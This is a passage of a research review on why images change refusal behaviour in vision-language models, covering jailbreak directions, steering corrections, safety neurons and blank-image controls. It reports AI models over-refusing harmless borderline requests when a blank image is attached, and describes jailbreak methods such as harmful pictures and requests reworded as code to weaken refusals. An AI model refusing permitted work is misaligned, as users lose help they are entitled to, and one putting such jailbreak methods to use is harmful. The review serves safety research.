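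Dataset style can't fully explain the difference, though. Zou and colleagues' harmless inputs also came from LLaVA-Instruct, yet their probes reached only about 65% on inputs with images. If style revealed which inputs were harmful, those probes should have done better. They were trained on far fewer examples, which makes any pattern harder to find. But the obvious difference between the two experiments is that one left the harmful words in the text and the other removed them. It would be strange if a backbone that refuses such words as plain text retained no trace of them once an image was attached.

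The separation between refused and answered inputs may partly reflect topic, because the answered group includes many requests that LLaVA-1.5 answers even as text, such as most of those about financial advice. The image didn't turn a refusal into an answer for these requests, since the model already answered them without it. Near the top of the network, part of the separation also reflects the different first words of refusals and answers, as in Liu, Shang and colleagues' plot.

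### Warnings inside harmful answers

The other main evidence for recognition comes from the answers. Wei and colleagues searched the harmful answers for phrases that acknowledge risk, illegality or ethical concerns, and found them in a substantial fraction. This held for implicitly harmful inputs too. In their example, LLaVA gives six steps for hacking into a device and then adds a reminder that hacking is illegal. A model that had treated the request as harmless would probably not have added that reminder.

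The keyword list is loose, however. Besides "illegal" and "unethical", it contains phrases such as "always ensure that" and "it is essential to", which appear in advice on almost anything. In the printed example, the sixth step says "it is essential to cover your tracks", so the search would count part of the harmful instructions as a safety warning. That answer also contains a real warning, so the count would still be right in this case. But the same search on answers to harmless how-to questions would be needed to tell how many of the hits are real warnings.

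Where a warning appears in the answer also matters. The image acts on the last-token activation before the model writes anything, whereas the reminder about the law comes after six steps of hacking instructions. By then those steps are part of the input, and the model may be reacting to its own text. A late warning shows that the model can recognise the harm by the end of the answer, but a warning in the first sentence would be better evidence that it recognised the harm when it began.

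### The jailbreak direction

To measure how an image turns a refusal into an answer, Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak direction. At each layer $l$, it runs from the average activation of refused harmful inputs to that of answered ones, scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{d}^{(l)} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}^{(l)}_{\text{answered}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}^{(l)}_{\text{refused}}}{\big\|\boldsymbol{\mu}^{(l)}_{\text{answered}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}^{(l)}_{\text{refused}}\big\|}$$

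The activation shift here is the difference between the request with its image and the same request without one, so no caption is needed. Its projection onto the jailbreak direction is the jailbreak-related shift:

$$s^{(l)} = \big(\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(I,T) - \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(\varnothing,T)\big)\cdot \mathbf{d}^{(l)}$$

An invented example with two axes shows how this differs from the safety direction. Let the first number stand for how harmful the request appears to the model and the second for how close the model is to refusing, with a refusal whenever the second is above 3. Harmless requests average $(0, 0)$, refused harmful ones $(4, 4)$ and answered harmful ones $(4, 0)$. The jailbreak direction is then $(0, -1)$. The phishing request lies at $(4, 4)$ as text and at $(5, 1)$ with the office photograph. The shift is $(1, -3)$ and the jailbreak-related part of it is 3. Removing that part gives

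$$(5, 1) - 3\,(0, -1) = (5, 4)$$

and the model refuses again. The safety direction runs from harmful to harmless text, here $(-4, -4)$. The shift has a projection of $(-1, -1)$ onto it, and subtracting this gives $(6, 2)$, which is still below the threshold. If images really do leave recognition intact, a correction along the safety direction spends part of its effect on an axis that didn't need correcting.

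The example also shows that a correction along the jailbreak direction can succeed whichever hypothesis is true, so its success can't settle which one is. Suppose the photograph had moved the request to $(1, 1)$, so that the model no longer recognised the harm. The jailbreak-related shift would again be 3, and removing it would give $(1, 4)$. The model would then refuse a request that it represented as nearly harmless. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the direction excludes harm recognition. If the model recognised less harm in the requests it answered, that difference would be part of the direction too.

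### How the shift varies

In the middle and later layers, harmful requests that the model answered had larger jailbreak-related shifts than those it refused, and harmless requests had shifts near zero. The researchers plot $s$ divided by the length of the whole shift. Because $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1, this is the cosine between the shift and the jailbreak direction. Like Zou and colleagues' cosine, it doesn't measure how far the activation moved.

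Answered requests score higher partly by definition. If the two groups have similar activations as plain text, the difference between their average shifts along $\mathbf{d}$ is the distance between the two averages that defined $\mathbf{d}$, which is always positive. But the pattern also held on other data, which the definition does not guarantee. A direction computed from HADES also separated answered from refused requests in MM-SafetyBench, in implicitly harmful inputs and in attacks that rotate, mirror or encode the content of the image. The direction evidently captures something general about the step from refusing to answering. It would do so even if the image had nothing to do with that step, since Arditi and colleagues found similarly general directions in text models.

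The near-zero result for harmless requests is hard to interpret because a model answers these with or without an image, so there is no change from refusing to answering for the direction to capture. Still, it is evidence against the idea that any image pushes any request towards compliance in the same way. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Yin and colleagues' result for harmless images, which came from requests that the model had refused as text.

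Wei and colleagues then kept the harm in the text and varied the image, adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to HADES's generated pictures, from 25% up to pure noise. The jailbreak-related shift and LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate both rose as more of the harmful picture remained visible. Noise had hardly lowered the unsafe rate in Liu, Shang and colleagues' test, but those photographs had no harmful content for the noise to hide.

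They also tested whether the image's relevance to the request matters, using CLIP to score the similarity between the two. HADES has five generated pictures for every request. The researchers ranked each set of five by similarity and compared the ranks. More similar pictures produced larger shifts and higher attack success rates. Every rank contained the same requests, so differences in wording can't explain this result. It also fits the pilot study for MM-SafetyBench, in which irrelevant photographs had no effect on LLaVA-1.5.

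The two results may be the same one, however, because a picture that matches a harmful request more closely probably shows more of the harm. The paper's claim that the shift explains these patterns is also too strong. The shift rises with the attack success rate, as expected of a measure of how close the model is to answering, but this doesn't explain why a matching picture brings the model closer. If only recognizing harm mattered, a picture of the harm should make a refusal more likely.

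### Removing the jailbreak-related shift

The correction, JRS-Rem, subtracts the jailbreak-related part from the last-token activation while the model computes its first word:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(l)} = \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(I,T) - s^{(l)}\,\mathbf{d}^{(l)} \qquad \text{if } \frac{s^{(l)}}{\|\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(I,T) - \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(\varnothing,T)\|} > 0.2$$

This returns the activation's component along $\mathbf{d}$ to its text-only value and leaves the rest of the image's effect unchanged. The threshold excludes from the correction inputs whose shift has little to do with refusal. For each model, the researchers computed the direction from 50 answered and 50 refused HADES inputs, using only inputs on which a keyword list and two classifiers, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, all agreed. To score the defence, they counted an attack as successful if at least two of the three labelled the answer harmful.

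On HADES requests with combined images, JRS-Rem lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%. The rate fell from 81.4% to 11.7% on MM-SafetyBench, and from 49.8% to 21.9% on RedTeam2K, a set of 2,000 harmful requests. The correction also worked on HADES with directions computed from each of the other two datasets, giving attack success rates of 13.2% and 13.6%. Directions computed from a single category, such as animal abuse, worked nearly as well on the other four categories, so the directions probably don't mainly encode topic.

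Wei and colleagues also found that, with the inputs unchanged, removing the jailbreak-related component restored most refusals, while adding it for requests that LLaVA had refused made the model answer most of them. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect in either case. Unlike the plots, these results show that movement along the direction controls whether the model refuses. They don't show which of the two hypotheses is right, for the reason given in the invented example. They also don't explain why images cause such movement.

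The correction barely affected performance on ordinary tasks. LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and its ScienceQA and MME scores did not change. This is largely due to the threshold, since without it the ScienceQA score fell from 64.0 to 59.3. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.2 using HADES and ScienceQA, two of the benchmarks they then reported results on, but this can't have helped much because the rates barely change between 0.1 and 0.2. A bigger problem, as with the earlier corrections, is that the researchers did not properly test for over-refusal.

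Newer models resisted more of the attacks on their own, so JRS-Rem had less to correct. On the same HADES inputs, the attack success rate without any defence was 14.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. JRS-Rem lowered all three rates.

### CMRM and ShiftDC run by a competitor

Wei and colleagues reran the two earlier corrections with the same inputs and judges. The table gives attack success rates on HADES with combined images, first when the text states the harm and then when the text is neutral. It also gives three measures of usefulness.

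| Model | Correction | HADES, harm in text | HADES, neutral text | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 84.9% | 67.0% | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ShiftDC | 72.9% | 60.4% | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CMRM | 74.5% | 52.6% | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 35.3% | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | none | 71.7% | 66.8% | 35.0 | 62.7 | 1895.8 |
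| ShareGPT4V-7B | ShiftDC | 26.5% | 47.3% | 35.6 | 63.1 | 1730.1 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | CMRM | 5.4% | 10.8% | 26.5 | 43.7 | 701.5 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | JRS-Rem | 2.1% | 9.2% | 35.0 | 62.7 | 1895.8 |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the earlier methods lowered the attack success rate from 84.9% by only 10 to 12 percentage points. CMRM also ruined the model's usefulness. On the MME benchmark, it and two other models corrected with CMRM did about as well as if they had never looked at the pictures. MME asks two yes-or-no questions about each picture, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Each of its 14 parts is worth up to 200 points, half for single correct answers and half for pictures with both answers correct. A model that answered "yes" to everything would get 50 points per part, or 700 in all. With CMRM, LLaVA scored 679.8, ShareGPT4V 701.5 and InternVL-Chat 639.7.

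These results are so far from the original ones that the two groups can hardly have run the same procedure. Liu, Shang and colleagues had measured only small losses of usefulness, so a score near 700 on MME suggests that something went wrong. One possible cause is the sign error in the equation Liu, Shang and colleagues published. Wei and colleagues describe CMRM as subtracting a vector that compares the text-only request with the blank-image version. If they took both the definition and the subtraction from the printed formulas, they pushed the activations away from the text region. That might explain the damage and the poor result on LLaVA, but CMRM's 5.4% on ShareGPT4V would then be surprising, unless the answers had become too incoherent to count as harmful.

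The ShiftDC rerun looks more credible, since MM-Vet and ScienceQA scores stayed close to the originals. But its effect on HADES ranged from 12 points on LLaVA to 45 on ShareGPT4V, even though the two models have similar designs and Vicuna backbones. If models recognize harm but fail to refuse, the safety direction would be the wrong one for explicitly harmful inputs, which would explain a weak effect. This hypothesis would not explain why the direction was wrong for LLaVA and fairly good for ShareGPT4V. Jiang, Liang and colleagues, who were also competitors, had found larger reductions for ShiftDC on LLaVA-1.5-7B, though with different attacks and a different judge.

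Researchers who compare a new method with older ones have tuned the new one and seldom have the same incentive to tune the others. JRS-Rem's advantage on ShareGPT4V is small on safety and large on usefulness, while on LLaVA it is very large on both. JRS-Rem's own numbers are probably sound, given the random control and the transfer across datasets. Until someone else repeats the rerun of CMRM and ShiftDC, preferably with the original code, it is weak evidence that those methods don't work on explicitly harmful inputs.

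### Two hypotheses or two kinds of input

The two views largely describe different inputs. A model can recognise harm from the text alone when the text states it. When the text is neutral, the model has to read the picture and connect it with the question, and sometimes it will fail to. Zou and colleagues' weak probe results on neutral text and Wei and colleagues' near-perfect separation on explicitly harmful text can therefore both be correct.

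The two explanations conflict when either is generalised. Zou and colleagues inferred from blank images that the visual modality itself makes requests seem safer to the model, which should then also apply to explicitly harmful requests. For those requests, the evidence favours a failure to refuse, though less strongly than the plots suggest because the datasets were mismatched. That explanation also agrees with the finding that text models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A small observation in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* also points to a failure to refuse. When adding a harmful image turned Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals into answers, about half of those answers mentioned the image before complying.

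Wei and colleagues also apply their hypothesis to implicitly harmful inputs. Their correction, JRS-Rem, lowered the attack success rate on these inputs, from 67.2% to 19.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench. But JRS-Rem returns the activation to its text-only position, and the text alone is now a harmless request to explain "this activity", so there should be no refusal to restore. Perhaps a request with no identifiable subject brings the model close to apologising or asking for clarification, and the judges counted those replies as safe. The attack success rate on the neutral text without an image would have helped to test this explanation. On HADES, LLaVA's rate after correction was 35.3% on neutral text, nearly three times the rate on explicit text, as one would expect if some of these failures occurred because the model did not recognise the harm.

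Better evidence about neutral text comes from video models. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *V-DEAL*, tested six of them on harmful videos paired with either harmful or harmless questions on the same topic. With harmless questions, the average attack success rate rose from 35.8% to 48.3%, and refusals fell from 53.1% to 14.2%. In a separate task, even the weakest model labeled the videos' content correctly 81% of the time. Models that understood the videos better did not refuse more often.

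Zhang and colleagues then projected activations onto a direction from answered to refused requests, roughly the jailbreak direction in reverse. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless question scored lower than a harmful question in text alone. In four of them, it scored higher than a harmless question without a video, so the video moved those models towards refusing, but not far enough. A prompt that required the models to base their decision on harmful content in the video lowered the average attack success rate from 48.3% to 0.8%, so they could use the video's content when instructed to.

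These results suggest that even with neutral text, a model can recognise harm and still fail to refuse. They don't rule out that models sometimes miss the harm, because labelling a video correctly is easier than detecting that an innocent-sounding question about it asks for help with a crime. A model might correctly label a video as lock picking and still answer a question about the tools as if it were asked out of curiosity.

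The distinction also affects what the missing safety data would need to teach. If an image kept the backbone from recognizing the harm, more examples of refusal would have to teach the model to recognize it. If the model recognizes the harm but answers anyway, it lacks a link between recognition and refusal when an image is present. Safety training on text alone never provided that link, so the broad missing-data account predicts this failure. Wei and colleagues did not vary the training, so their measurements fit equally well with that account and with one in which the activation shift is a cause in its own right.

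## August and September 2026: models on which the effect vanishes or reverses

Most of the evidence for an activation shift comes from LLaVA-1.5 and models built like it. In August and September 2026, two groups ran the blank-image control from the early behavioural studies on newer models. Adding a blank image hardly changed how often several of these models refused, and it made others refuse more often.

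### Ten models under eight image conditions

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, by researchers at the Japanese company SB Intuitions, covers ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received 472 harmful requests as text alone and with seven kinds of image: a white square, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and the request in print, in handwriting and as a poster. The typed text stated the harm in every condition. GPT-4o judged whether the model refused. The table gives refusal rates for five of the eight conditions.

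| Model | Text alone | White image | Ordinary photograph | Harmful picture | Printed request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 76.9% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 99.3% | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
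| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 94.2% | 91.5% | 81.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 77.3% | 67.8% | 67.8% |

The two larger Qwen3-VL models, both versions of Qwen3.5, and Gemma-4 refused more than 90% of the requests in all eight conditions. The white image changed the average refusal rate across all ten models by about 0.1 percentage points, but it lowered the rate by 5.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 7.4 for GLM-4.1V, and raised it by 10 for Qwen3-VL-2B. An ordinary photograph never lowered any model's rate by more than 2 points. Similarly, irrelevant photographs had no effect on LLaVA-1.5 in the pilot study for MM-SafetyBench.

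The researchers kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which biases the comparison towards higher refusal rates for text. The set can include requests that a model only just refuses as text, and a change to the input may lead the model to answer them. Refusals rose in Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4 despite this bias. The selection also removed most borderline requests, and a model that refuses 98% of text requests has little room to refuse more when an image is added. A refusal rate that stays near 100% is therefore weak evidence that the image has no effect inside the model.

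Models refused much less reliably when the harmful content was only in the image. The researchers paired harmful pictures with one neutral text, which asked for the steps of the activity shown. GLM-4.1V refused 10.4% of these inputs, Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4%, and the other eight models fell in between. When the image showed the harmful request as printed text, refusal rates ranged from 61.7% to 100%. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the inputs with pictures and 89.2% of those with printed text. The researchers infer that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can read from the image. Shayegani and colleagues also found that image inputs remain a weak point. In their direct-harm set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93.6% of the harmful requests that asked for a text answer, but three of the five models refused fewer than 60%.

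Models also refused some harmless questions paired with unrelated harmful pictures, but often not because the pictures were harmful. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.6% of these questions when the picture was harmful and 18.4% when it was an ordinary photograph. It may have refused because the question had nothing to do with the picture.

### Searching for safety neurons

In the same study, the researchers searched the backbones for the neurons that produce refusals. A neuron here is a single number in one of the vectors that a layer computes. Each model has on the order of a million, too many to test one by one, so the researchers first narrowed the set. They recorded activations at the last input position for harmful inputs that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, trained linear probes to tell the two apart, and kept the roughly 2,000 neurons that differed most.

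They then tested up to 500 of these candidates by intervention. For each neuron $n$, they replaced its value on a harmful input with its average over harmless inputs and measured how much less likely the answer became to open with a refusal word:

$$\Delta P_n = P_{\text{refuse}}^{\text{original}} - P_{\text{refuse}}^{\text{patched}}$$

A neuron counted as a safety neuron if its average $\Delta P_n$ over 250 harmful inputs was clearly larger than the averages for 300 control neurons. Other neurons can take over when one is silenced, so the researchers held all the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and searched again, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 safety neurons in the three rounds.

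They ran the search once with text requests and once with images. In the image version, every picture came with the same neutral question, so harmful and harmless inputs differed only in the picture. The text search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Holding these neurons at their average activations on harmless inputs lowered refusals of directly harmful requests by 43 points on average across the eight image conditions. The effect ranged from 87 points in Qwen3-VL-2B to 8 in Qwen3.5-9B.

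The image search found at most nine neurons in any model and none in two of them. The result for GLM-4.1V means little because the model refused so few of the test images that there was hardly any behaviour to locate. Silencing the neurons found in the other models lowered refusals by up to 40 points on further images from the same collection, but by no more than 6.3 points on images from outside it. The neurons probably respond to features of that collection, which drew over 80% of its harmful pictures from a single dataset.

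Some of the text neurons control how a refusal is worded more than whether the model refuses. The test checks only the first word of the answer, and a model can refuse without a stock phrase. In Qwen3.5-9B, silencing the neurons made stock refusal phrases much rarer, but the refusal rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell only about a tenth as much.

Silencing the text neurons also lowered refusals by 20 points on average when the harm was in the picture alone. It seems that models refuse harmful pictures partly through the same neurons they use to refuse harmful text, and that pictures activate those neurons less reliably. That fits Wei and colleagues' idea of a missing link between recognising harm and refusing. The study found the same asymmetry in four models whose developers describe them as natively multimodal, meaning that the developers did not add vision to a finished language model. Liu,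 Shang and colleagues had blamed the separate training of the vision and language parts, but that can't easily explain the asymmetry in these four models.

### Five directions or fifty

In its best-known contrast, the study reports that about five directions capture text safety, while visual safety needs at least 50. For each kind of input, the researchers found the directions that best separate harmful from harmless activations at one layer and removed them, as Arditi and colleagues had done with a single direction. The table shows how many points Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, judged by keywords, fell when they removed these directions and when they removed the same number of random ones.

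| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Images | Images, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

The text effect levels off at five directions, where refusals have fallen by only five points. Nearly all of the model's text refusals survived, so those five directions can't contain most of what produces them. For images, random directions account for more of the effect as the number of directions grows. After subtracting the effect of random directions, one direction lowers refusals by 25 points, five by 22 and fifty by 28. The first direction therefore accounts for almost all of the effect that chance doesn't explain. In three Qwen3-VL models, the image effect grew by 9 to 35 points between 5 and 50 directions, but the study has no random comparison for them.

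The difference in neuron counts is better supported. It suggests that the text half of refusal is easier to locate than the visual half, but it provides little evidence about how many dimensions either occupies.

### The same white image for every request

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, also avoided requests that models refuse almost automatically. They tested four hosted models, available only through their developers' services, and seven open models that they ran themselves, one of them also through a commercial host. None of the hosted models was its developer's newest by then.

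Within a condition, every request came with exactly the same image file, so the image could not tell the model anything about a particular request. Each request also served as its own comparison. If $b$ of $N$ requests change from an answer to a refusal when the image is added, and $c$ change the other way, the effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{N}$$

If the image made no difference, each response that changed would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. An exact McNemar test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the responses to 32 of 100 requests changed to refusals and none changed back, which gives a probability of $2 \times 2^{-32}$, or about 1 in 2 billion. The researchers collected both halves of every comparison in the same run because the models gave somewhat different answers between runs,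 even at settings meant to prevent that.

The harmless requests included ordinary instructions (neutral) and requests from the OR-Bench dataset that sound harmful but aren't (borderline). The attack success rate (ASR) comes from a set of harmful requests in the same dataset. Each cell shows the rate without an image, then with a white image.

| Hosted model | Neutral, refused | Borderline, refused | Harmful, ASR |
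| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

On three of the four models, a white image raised refusals of borderline requests by 23 to 51 points. It also lowered those models' attack success rate (ASR), though GPT-4o mini's 5-point drop could be due to chance. A white image had the opposite effect on LLaVA-1.5. The image seems to make the three models more likely to refuse in general, but this shows only on requests near the boundary between answering and refusing, since refusals of neutral requests barely changed except on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

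The 100 borderline requests covered only deception and harassment because the researchers had taken them from the top of a file sorted by topic. When they repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 requests from all ten topics, refusals rose slightly more than before for two models and clearly more for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude's refusal rate for borderline requests about deception rose from 7% to 87%.

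### Controls for length and for the mention of an image

The 2024 blank-image test could not separate the effect of an image from that of a longer input. Zhang and colleagues separated the two on Qwen3-VL-8B, which turns larger images into more visual tokens. They padded the borderline requests with a neutral sentence, repeated until it added as many tokens as a white image would.

| Tokens added | Refused, text padding | Refused, white image |
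| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 54% | 54% |
| about 64 | 47% | 73% |
| about 260 | 50% | 76% |
| about 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

Padding never raised the refusal rate, while the image raised it every time, and more so at larger sizes, so length doesn't explain the effect on this model. The result may not carry over to LLaVA-1.5, where Ding, Li and Zhang found that several hundred garbled words apparently weakened refusals. The padding here was a repeated English sentence, which is easier to ignore than garbled words.

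Another possibility is that the model reacts to being told about an image. To test this, the researchers added a system message that mentioned an image in words that were true whether or not one was attached. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 51% of borderline requests with neither image nor message, 59% with the message alone, 81% with the image alone and 79% with both. When the message was present, adding the image still turned 20 answers into refusals and no refusals into answers. The 8-point rise from the message alone could be chance, but the test was too small to exclude a modest effect.

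A white image alone did not change Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate, but refusals rose from 15% to 47% when a system message called the image a placeholder and told the model to disregard it. With no image in the message, the instruction "Respond to the text of the request" raised refusals from 14% to 24%, and a further sentence saying that any attached file was only a placeholder raised them to 40%. Changing "file" to "image" made no difference. The model evidently responded to the claim that something was attached, which no account based on visual tokens would predict.

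On the other three hosted models, the instruction to disregard the image removed only 6 to 12 points of a 23-to-54-point rise. Yin and colleagues had found an "ignore the image" instruction similarly ineffective where images weaken refusals. With that instruction, the refusal rate reached only 14%, or 22% with more emphatic wording.

The extra caution could be a reasonable guess if people attach images more often to risky requests. Zhang and colleagues can't rule that out, but they point out that such a guess should not depend on which empty image the user attaches. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black square than with a white one of the same size, while GPT-4o mini treated all the test images about the same. The researchers did not test natural photographs, so it is uncertain how far the rise in refusals extends to everyday use.

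### Open models move in both directions

A hosted service's refusals may come from filters outside the model. The open models, which the researchers ran without any filter, show that refusals don't require one.

| Open model | Borderline, refused | Harmful, ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% → 2% | 37% → 76% |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
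| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72% → 80% | 2% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37% → 38% | 4% → 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% → 82% | 2% → 1% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B still behaved as it had in 2024. Adding the white image led it to answer 39 more of 100 harmful requests, and no request went from answered to refused. Without the image, its answer to a request about phishing called phishing illegal and unethical before helping. With the image, the answer opened with "Here is a detailed guide:". A blank image can therefore remove the kind of warning that Wei and colleagues took as a sign that the model recognises harm. This one example doesn't show whether the model still recognised the harm when it left out the warning.

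Pixtral-12B, a model from the French company Mistral, changed in the same direction as LLaVA. Its ASR rose by 33 points when a GPT model judged the answers and by 30 when a Gemini model did. Zhang and colleagues correctly report that Pixtral showed no extra refusals of harmless requests, but its refusal rate on them started at 4%, which left little room for a fall. A white image may well have made Pixtral more compliant on borderline requests too, but it almost always answered those anyway.

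The Qwen models allow a comparison within one family, using the same judge and input files. The white image raised refusals of borderline requests by 8 points in Qwen2-VL-7B, 1 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 28 in Qwen3-VL-8B. The 8-point rise could be chance, and it is hard to compare with the others because it started from a refusal rate of 72%. The large effect appeared between two consecutive releases, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. The SB Intuitions results fit this pattern, since the white image lowered refusals slightly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and raised them in two of the three Qwen3-VL models.

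Zhang and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL-8B for closer study because it showed the largest effect of five open models in a first scan. Choosing a model this way tends to exaggerate the effect, but two further runs gave rises of 28 and 29 points, compared with the original 32. However, the controls for length and for mention of an image come only from this model.

Even in Qwen3-VL-8B, the white image did not always make refusal more likely. The researchers rewrote 100 harmful requests in forms that weaken refusals, to give the image more successful attacks to prevent.

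| Form of the harmful request | ASR without image | ASR with white image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| plain | 17% | 7% |
| set theory | 52% | 40% |
| formal logic | 51% | 46% |
| computer code | 63% | 73% |

The fall for plain requests is clear. All ten answers that changed had begun with a refusal and then helped anyway, and adding the image made those refusals hold. The rise for requests in code narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.052$). If the rise is real, whether an image weakens or strengthens refusals depends on the form of the request as well as on the model.

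### Unanswered questions about ordinary pictures

A third study, Gupta and Chakraborty's *When Safety Overrides Vision* (August 2026), is about a different kind of refusal. It asked three VLMs harmless questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain whenever the answer was uncertain or not visible. The paper calls this instruction a safety constraint, but it concerns unsupported answers rather than harmful requests. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) also distinguishes refusing a harmful request from declining a question that can't be answered from the picture.

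With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on 32% of questions from VQA-v2, a general benchmark, and 56% from POPE, which asks whether an object is present. Without the instruction, it had answered every question. To see whether the model still used the image when it abstained, Gupta and Chakraborty corrupted the image and measured the change in the score of the answer's first word. The score changed both when the model abstained and when it answered.

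They then computed a refusal direction by taking the difference between the mean activations for abstentions and answers, and subtracted it at each layer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Benchmark | Intervention | Correct | Abstained | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQA-v2 | none | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| VQA-v2 | refusal direction subtracted | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| GQA | none | 53% | 28% | 19% |
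| GQA | refusal direction subtracted | 63% | 5% | 32% |
| POPE | none | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| POPE | refusal direction subtracted | 68% | 1% | 33% |

Subtracting the direction made the model answer again. On VQA-v2, most of the recovered answers were right, which supports the claim that the model had the information but failed to use it. On POPE, correct answers rose by 27 points and incorrect ones by 30. POPE's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would produce roughly the same split, and abstaining may have been appropriate. Phi-3-Vision did better on POPE, where its correct answers rose from 55% to 85% and its errors fell.

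This result is relevant to the weakened refusals because it shows that a model can switch between answering and declining while its answer still depends on the picture, as ShiftDC and JRS-Rem both assume. It doesn't help explain why an image would weaken or strengthen refusals of harmful text, because the change came from the instruction and the image was present throughout.

### What a change of sign implies

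The same white square made LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral answer more harmful requests, made Qwen3-VL-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse more harmless ones, and did little to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zou and colleagues had inferred from blank images that the visual modality itself makes requests look safer to the backbone, but these results show that this isn't a general property of images. All of the open models receive visual tokens that never occur in text, so these unfamiliar vectors alone don't determine whether a model refuses more or less.

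The activation-shift account is consistent with this if the direction of the shift depends on the checkpoint, the set of weights that a developer releases. In the two-axis example of Wei and colleagues' method, the photograph lowered the second number from 4 to 1, below the refusal threshold of 3. In another checkpoint, an image might raise it from 2 to 4, and the model would refuse a borderline request that it answers without the image. A request at 8 or at 0 would get the same response with or without the image in either checkpoint, which may be why responses to clearly harmful and clearly neutral requests changed so little in the newer models.

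This is only an illustration, since Zhang and colleagues recorded answers but not activations. Researchers could test the account directly on the open models. If it is right, adding a white image to borderline requests should move the last-token activation along the jailbreak direction in LLaVA-1.5 and against it in Qwen3-VL-8B. If the activations moved towards compliance in both, that would be evidence against the account. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that visual processing can push refusals either way within a single model, reporting that steering the early layers of the vision encoder could both induce and suppress them.

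Developers may have added safety data with images since 2024, and some models may have learned from it to treat an image as a reason for caution. Training on VLGuard had similarly led models to refuse harmless questions paired with white images. But outsiders can't check this explanation for the hosted models, because the developers don't disclose their training data and the weights aren't available to inspect. Comparing the open Qwen releases doesn't settle it either, because the vision encoder, the pretraining data and the safety training all changed between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Zhang and colleagues therefore list the role of safety training as a hypothesis. Testing it would require running the white-image test and the activation measurements on two versions of one model that differ only in whether their safety data included images.
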